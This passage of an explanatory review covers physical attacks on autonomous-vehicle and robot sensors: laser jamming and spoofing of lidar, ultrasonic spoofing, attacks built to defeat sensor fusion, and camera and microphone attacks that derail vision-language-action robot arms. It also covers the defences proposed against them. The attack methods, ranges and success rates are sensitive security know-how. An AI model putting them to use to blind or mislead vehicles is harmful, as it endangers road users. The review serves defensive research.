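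PLA-LiDAR does little to answer the objection, since it tested only the VLP-16 and the RS-16. PhantomLiDAR answers more of it. Four of the five lidars it tested randomise their timing, three of these also encode their pulses, and all four lost points. Two of the lidars it tested, the RS-M1 and RS-M1P, are already common in production cars. But the three with encoded pulses lost only part of the point cloud when attacked from 30 centimetres away. The 5.5-metre range and the success rates above 80% on moving vehicles come from the VLP-16, and the team did not test a commercial self-driving car.

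Jin and colleagues drew their pedestrian on the RS-16 as well as the VLP-16, although they list the RS-16 as having random timing. This does not fit neatly with the 2023 study. Weak randomisation could be the reason, as the differences between the Helios and the Pixell suggest. If so, a specification that lists random timing is a poor guide to how well the feature protects a lidar.

### Road tests and new targets since 2025

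The 2025 study by Sato and colleagues addressed remaining doubts about whether laser attacks work at driving speed and from a distance. An infrared camera located the victim's lidar by the light it emitted, and a motor kept the laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. With the car driving at 60 kilometres per hour, jamming a newer lidar with random timing hid a pedestrian in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

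The team also found a way to defeat fingerprinting. If the false pulses are close enough together, one of them will match the expected gap, but a laser that fires so fast overheats and weakens. The team therefore fired the laser only while the lidar was scanning the object they wanted to hide. In a stationary test, this hid a car from an XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

The result on the road was less clear. In a test at 60 kilometres per hour against another fingerprinting lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian every time at 40 to 70 metres. At 20 to 30 metres the success rate was 50%, but the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that distance even without an attack. The test therefore provides no evidence that the attack worked close to the braking distance.

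Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle ran into an inflatable car at 5 kilometres per hour and, in a separate test at 15 kilometres per hour, stopped for a false wall. These end-to-end tests followed the attack from the sensor to the vehicle's behaviour, but the vehicle's lidar, a VLP-32c, has neither random timing nor fingerprinting.

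Other researchers have attacked localisation instead of object detection. In localisation, a car compares its point cloud with a map to find its position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation methods on real ground vehicles. Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues made them more effective there by changing the false points over time. They also proposed a defence that uses the car's inertial sensors to detect false movement.

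Stronger protection inside the lidar reduces its range. Eye-safety rules limit the total laser power, so each pulse in a fingerprint of N pulses gets 1/N of the power, and the range falls to about 1/√N of what a single pulse would reach. Using four pulses instead of one would halve the range. Random timing doesn't reduce the range, and the 2023 study recommended it for all future lidars, with as much variation as possible.

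Neither feature restores a scene that jamming has already scrambled. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the finished point cloud of a jammed scene contains almost no information for recovering the original shapes. It instead uses the full waveform, the record of received light over time from which the lidar normally extracts a single distance.

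## From false readings to driving decisions, and the proposed defences

A car that parks itself acts almost directly on a distance reading, so in 2016 jamming the ultrasonic sensors was enough to make a Tesla hit an obstacle. At driving speed, a false reading has to pass through much more software before it can make the car brake, swerve or fail to stop. In their review, Zhang and colleagues traced each kind of attack through that software. They found that few published attacks had been tested against sensor fusion, one of the stages most likely to correct the error.

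### What an error has to survive

Object detectors sometimes make mistakes even without an attacker, so the programs that process their output correct for brief errors. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames and keeps the object through a few missed detections. A false object has to persist for several frames before the car treats it as an obstacle.

A per-frame success rate can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. In road tests, Ji and colleagues used sound to hide objects in about 98% of frames and to create them in about 44%. If only an error lasting five frames in a row affects the car, and the attack succeeds or fails independently in each frame, hiding lasts long enough about 90% of the time (0.98⁵) and creating only 1.6%. Real frames are not independent, because a blur that works in one will probably work in the next, so the true figure for creating objects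 lies somewhere between 1.6% and 44%.

The error also has to be in the right place. A false object makes a car brake hard only if it seems close, but a nearby object reflects many laser pulses, so it is difficult to fake. Zhang and colleagues consider it hard to create a false object within 5 metres of a modern lidar. They think a moving false vehicle further away is more practical. The tracker gives it a speed, the prediction program extends its path into the car's lane, and the car brakes to avoid the predicted collision.

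Tracking and prediction can therefore magnify an error as well as correct it. Zhang and colleagues tried this on recorded street scenes by putting errors directly into the data:

- They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". Within half a second the tracker dropped the car, and the new "motorcycle" had too short a history for the software to predict its path.
- They delayed the lidar data by one second. A detector that combines lidar and camera data then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
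- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The prediction program then expected another vehicle to accelerate towards the car.

The trials show how the software responds to such errors, but not that an attacker could cause them on a road.

Complete driving systems also contain safeguards that simplified research set-ups leave out. Apollo smooths each object's path before predicting where it will go, and it may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving. Another research group placed objects around a parked car to make a victim's software predict that the car would pull out, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car.

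### Which attacks could reach the driving plan

For each attack, the review records what else must be true before the error affects driving. The table gives these conditions for USSLab's attacks.

| Attack | Resulting error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring the camera picture with sound | False object | The camera outweighs the other sensors |
| Sound combined with a printed patch | False sign | A suitable road situation, and no map data |
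| Laser stripe in the camera picture | Wrong traffic light colour | A traffic light ahead |
| False or missing lidar points | False or hidden object | The lidar outweighs the other sensors |
| Radar jamming | Hidden object | The car relies on radar alone |

The traffic light attack does not have to overcome another sensor, because lidar and radar cannot detect colour and a map shows only that a light exists, not whether it is red. The other attacks on objects all depend on how the car combines its sensors. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion.

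The conditions are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. Two specialists mapped each attack by hand and resolved their disagreements through discussion. Fifteen researchers then checked maps of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the maps correct or largely correct on each point, but only 53% approved of how they handled uncertainty.

### Blocking the signal or checking its origin

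Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu named the underlying problem in the title of their 2018 essay, *Risks of Trusting the Physics of Sensors*. Software usually treats a sensor reading as a fact about the world, even though more than one physical cause can produce the same reading.

USSLab has recommended soundproofing and shielding, the most direct defences, but neither can keep out the kind of signal a sensor needs to receive. Some drones have another protection against sound because their flight controllers contain several inertial sensors that resonate differently, so a tone that disturbs one may not affect the others. The same arrangement might protect a camera's stabiliser.

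Alternatively, a sensor can check whether an incoming signal is an echo of its own pulse. An ordinary ultrasonic sensor always sends the same pulse, so an attacker has only one pulse to copy. *Analyzing and Enhancing the Security of Ultrasonic Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2018), which Ji co-authored, proposed that the sensor vary the waveform it sends and compare each returning sound with it. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes this as a challenge-response scheme, in which the altered pulse is the challenge and only a matching echo is a valid response. The sensor can then discard the false echo and still report the distance to the real obstacle.

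Lou, Yan and colleagues (2021) objected in *SoundFence* that many commercial ultrasonic sensors cannot change the frequency or strength of their pulses, and that custom sensors would cost manufacturers more. (This is Qiben Yan of Michigan State University, not Chen Yan of USSLab.) Their defence changes only the timing of the pulses, which existing sensors can do.

Some sensors wait a fixed time after each echo before sending the next pulse. If an attacker's pulses arrive at a steady rate, the false obstacle stays at a constant distance. For example, if each false pulse arrives 6 milliseconds after the sensor's own, the obstacle appears about 1 metre away. If the sensor then waits 2 milliseconds longer before its next pulse, the next false pulse arrives only 4 milliseconds after the sensor's, and the obstacle jumps to 0.5 × 0.004 × 340, or 0.68 metres. A real obstacle's echo takes the same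 time however long the sensor waits, so randomly varying the wait makes only the false readings jump about.

The system also looks for differences between the weaker side echoes of real reflections and those of injected pulses. In the experiments it detected more than 95% of abnormal readings and raised very few false alarms. However, Lou and colleagues used off-the-shelf sensors and acknowledged that sensors in cars may differ in frequency, beam shape and range.

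A well-equipped attacker could listen to each pulse and immediately send back a copy that would pass a waveform check. But sound has to travel from the sensor to the attacker's device and back, so the false obstacle could not seem closer than the device. Authentication therefore limits the attack even when it cannot detect the copy.

### Checking sensors against one another

The 2018 study also proposed a defence that uses several ultrasonic sensors. One sensor sends a pulse, and all of them receive the echoes. Echoes from a real obstacle arrive at times that fit a single position. A false pulse comes from the attacker's device, so its arrival times do not fit the obstacle it imitates, and the differences between them help to locate the attacker. The defence works with ultrasonic sensors alone, as long as several can receive the same echo.

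Sensor fusion extends the comparison to different kinds of sensor. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, distinguish two main methods. In early fusion, the software combines camera and lidar data before looking for objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software matches their detections, for example by checking whether the boxes around an object overlap.

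Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree, and no simple rule is safe against every attack. Suppose an attack makes a camera miss a real car 90% of the time, an untouched lidar misses it 5% of the time, and the two sensors' errors are independent. If the software accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses the car only when both sensors do, which is 4.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.05). If it requires both sensors to detect the car, it detects the car only 9.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.95) and misses it 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than the attacked camera would alone.

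If the attack instead creates a fake object, the camera might report it 40% of the time and the lidar, through ordinary error, 1% of the time. The rule that worked better for the real car would then work worse.

| | Attacked camera | Untouched lidar | Either sensor is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car missed | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 90.5% |
| False object accepted | 40% | 1% | 40.6% | 0.4% |

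A designer mainly worried about collisions can have the car brake when either sensor detects an obstacle, and accept some needless braking. Requiring both sensors to agree makes the car less likely to brake for nothing on a motorway, but an attacker then has to blind only one sensor to hide a car. Real systems usually weigh confidence scores rather than count votes, and early fusion lets the model learn how much to rely on each sensor. This can reduce the trade-off, but the software still has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

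In *Unity is Strength?* (2024), USSLab built a benchmark to test whether fusion makes a detector more robust and how the method of fusion affects the result. It compares seven detectors that use fusion with five that use a single sensor, under five kinds of lidar attack and six kinds of camera attack. It simulates the damage that physical attacks do to the data, rather than ordinary faults such as bad weather. Zhang and colleagues conclude from published benchmarks that fusion makes a system more robust when an attack affects one sensor. They add that an attacker who takes fusion into account can still corrupt the combined result.

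### Attacks designed to defeat fusion

The figures in the worked example assume that the attacker doesn't affect the lidar. If the attacker also makes the lidar miss the car 90% of the time, a system that accepts a detection from either sensor misses the car 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90). If each sensor reports a false object 40% of the time, a system that requires both to agree accepts the false object 16% of the time (0.40 × 0.40), and more often if the attacker makes the two errors coincide.

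Researchers have found several ways to produce matching errors. In 2021, Cao and colleagues made a physical object that both camera and lidar detectors missed. The attack needs no aiming or timing, but someone has to put the object on the road.

In 2022, Spencer Hallyburton and colleagues at Duke University misled the combined camera and lidar system by attacking only the lidar. Their "frustum attack" works because a camera measures distance poorly. A box around a car in a picture could correspond to objects at many distances, and these possible positions form a widening region of space called a frustum. False lidar points inside that region are consistent with the picture even when they put the car at the wrong distance.

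In Power Systems Design, Miroslav Pajic, who leads the Duke laboratory, recommended stereo cameras as a countermeasure. Two cameras with overlapping views can estimate distance, which the car could compare with the lidar's measurement. Hallyburton thought stereo cameras would be a more reliable check, but said that nobody had sufficiently validated software for deciding whether the two sensors agree or "what to do if it is found they are inconsistent". Deciding what to do is the harder problem, because if a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can easily stop it by making them disagree.

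In 2026, Khan and colleagues simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with lidar spoofing. It produced false objects that the fusion software accepted with high confidence and that single-sensor defences did not detect. This supports the conclusion of the arithmetic above, that agreement between sensors is weak evidence when one attacker controls both. But the simulation leaves out the difficulty of hitting two sensors on a moving car at the same time. Only a few of the 48 attack studies in their review concerned fusion.

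Some checks look for impossible behaviour over time instead of comparing sensors. They can flag an object that flickers, jumps sideways or casts no lidar shadow. According to Zhang and colleagues, these checks work best outdoors, where there are many details to compare. But they depend on the attack being imprecise or intermittent, so they are less likely to detect one that is steady enough to get past the tracker. A separate program can also monitor the car's planned movements, but it is better at catching large or lasting deviations than subtle ones. Cars could also compare their detections with those of nearby cars, if the connection is reliable and the data is trustworthy.

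### Training models on attacked data

The last group of defences changes the model instead of its input. In adversarial training, developers add attacked examples to the training data so that the model learns to work despite them. The review by Zhang and colleagues covers this method for detectors and prediction programs, but excludes cars in which a single model turns sensor data directly into driving actions. Such a car may have no separate tracker to smooth out a brief error.

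In *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Ji co-authored, his group tested four models of this kind for robots. These vision-language-action models turn camera pictures and a spoken instruction into the movements of a robot arm. The team simulated six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, including the sound, laser and electromagnetic attacks that USSLab had developed for cameras. They then carried out the attacks on a real arm that had to pick up a block and put it somewhere else.

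The four models completed 33 of 40 attempts without an attack and 12 of 240 under the six camera attacks. The arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong thing or moved erratically. Blinding the camera with a laser kept all four models from completing any attempt.

The simulator made the model pi0-fast look much safer than it was on the real arm, although Lu and colleagues describe the simulated and physical results as strongly aligned. In the simulator, it completed 36% to 99% of attempts under the strongest camera attacks, depending on the attack and the set of tasks. On the real arm, it failed all 60 attempts under camera attack. The team had adapted the models to the real arm with only one hour of recorded demonstrations, which may have left them more fragile.

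As a defence, the team retrained the models with attacked pictures in 30% of the data. OpenVLA, the most vulnerable model, improved most. Under medium blur it had completed almost no tasks, and after retraining it completed between 8% and 67%, depending on the set of tasks. Without an attack, its completion rate fell by about three percentage points. Retraining helped much less against interference that cut out part of the picture and joined the rest together, and OpenVLA still completed no more than 36% of tasks in any set under that attack. Lu and colleagues tested the retrained models only in the simulator, at medium strength, and against the same six kinds of attack used in training. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the models would perform under other kinds of attack.
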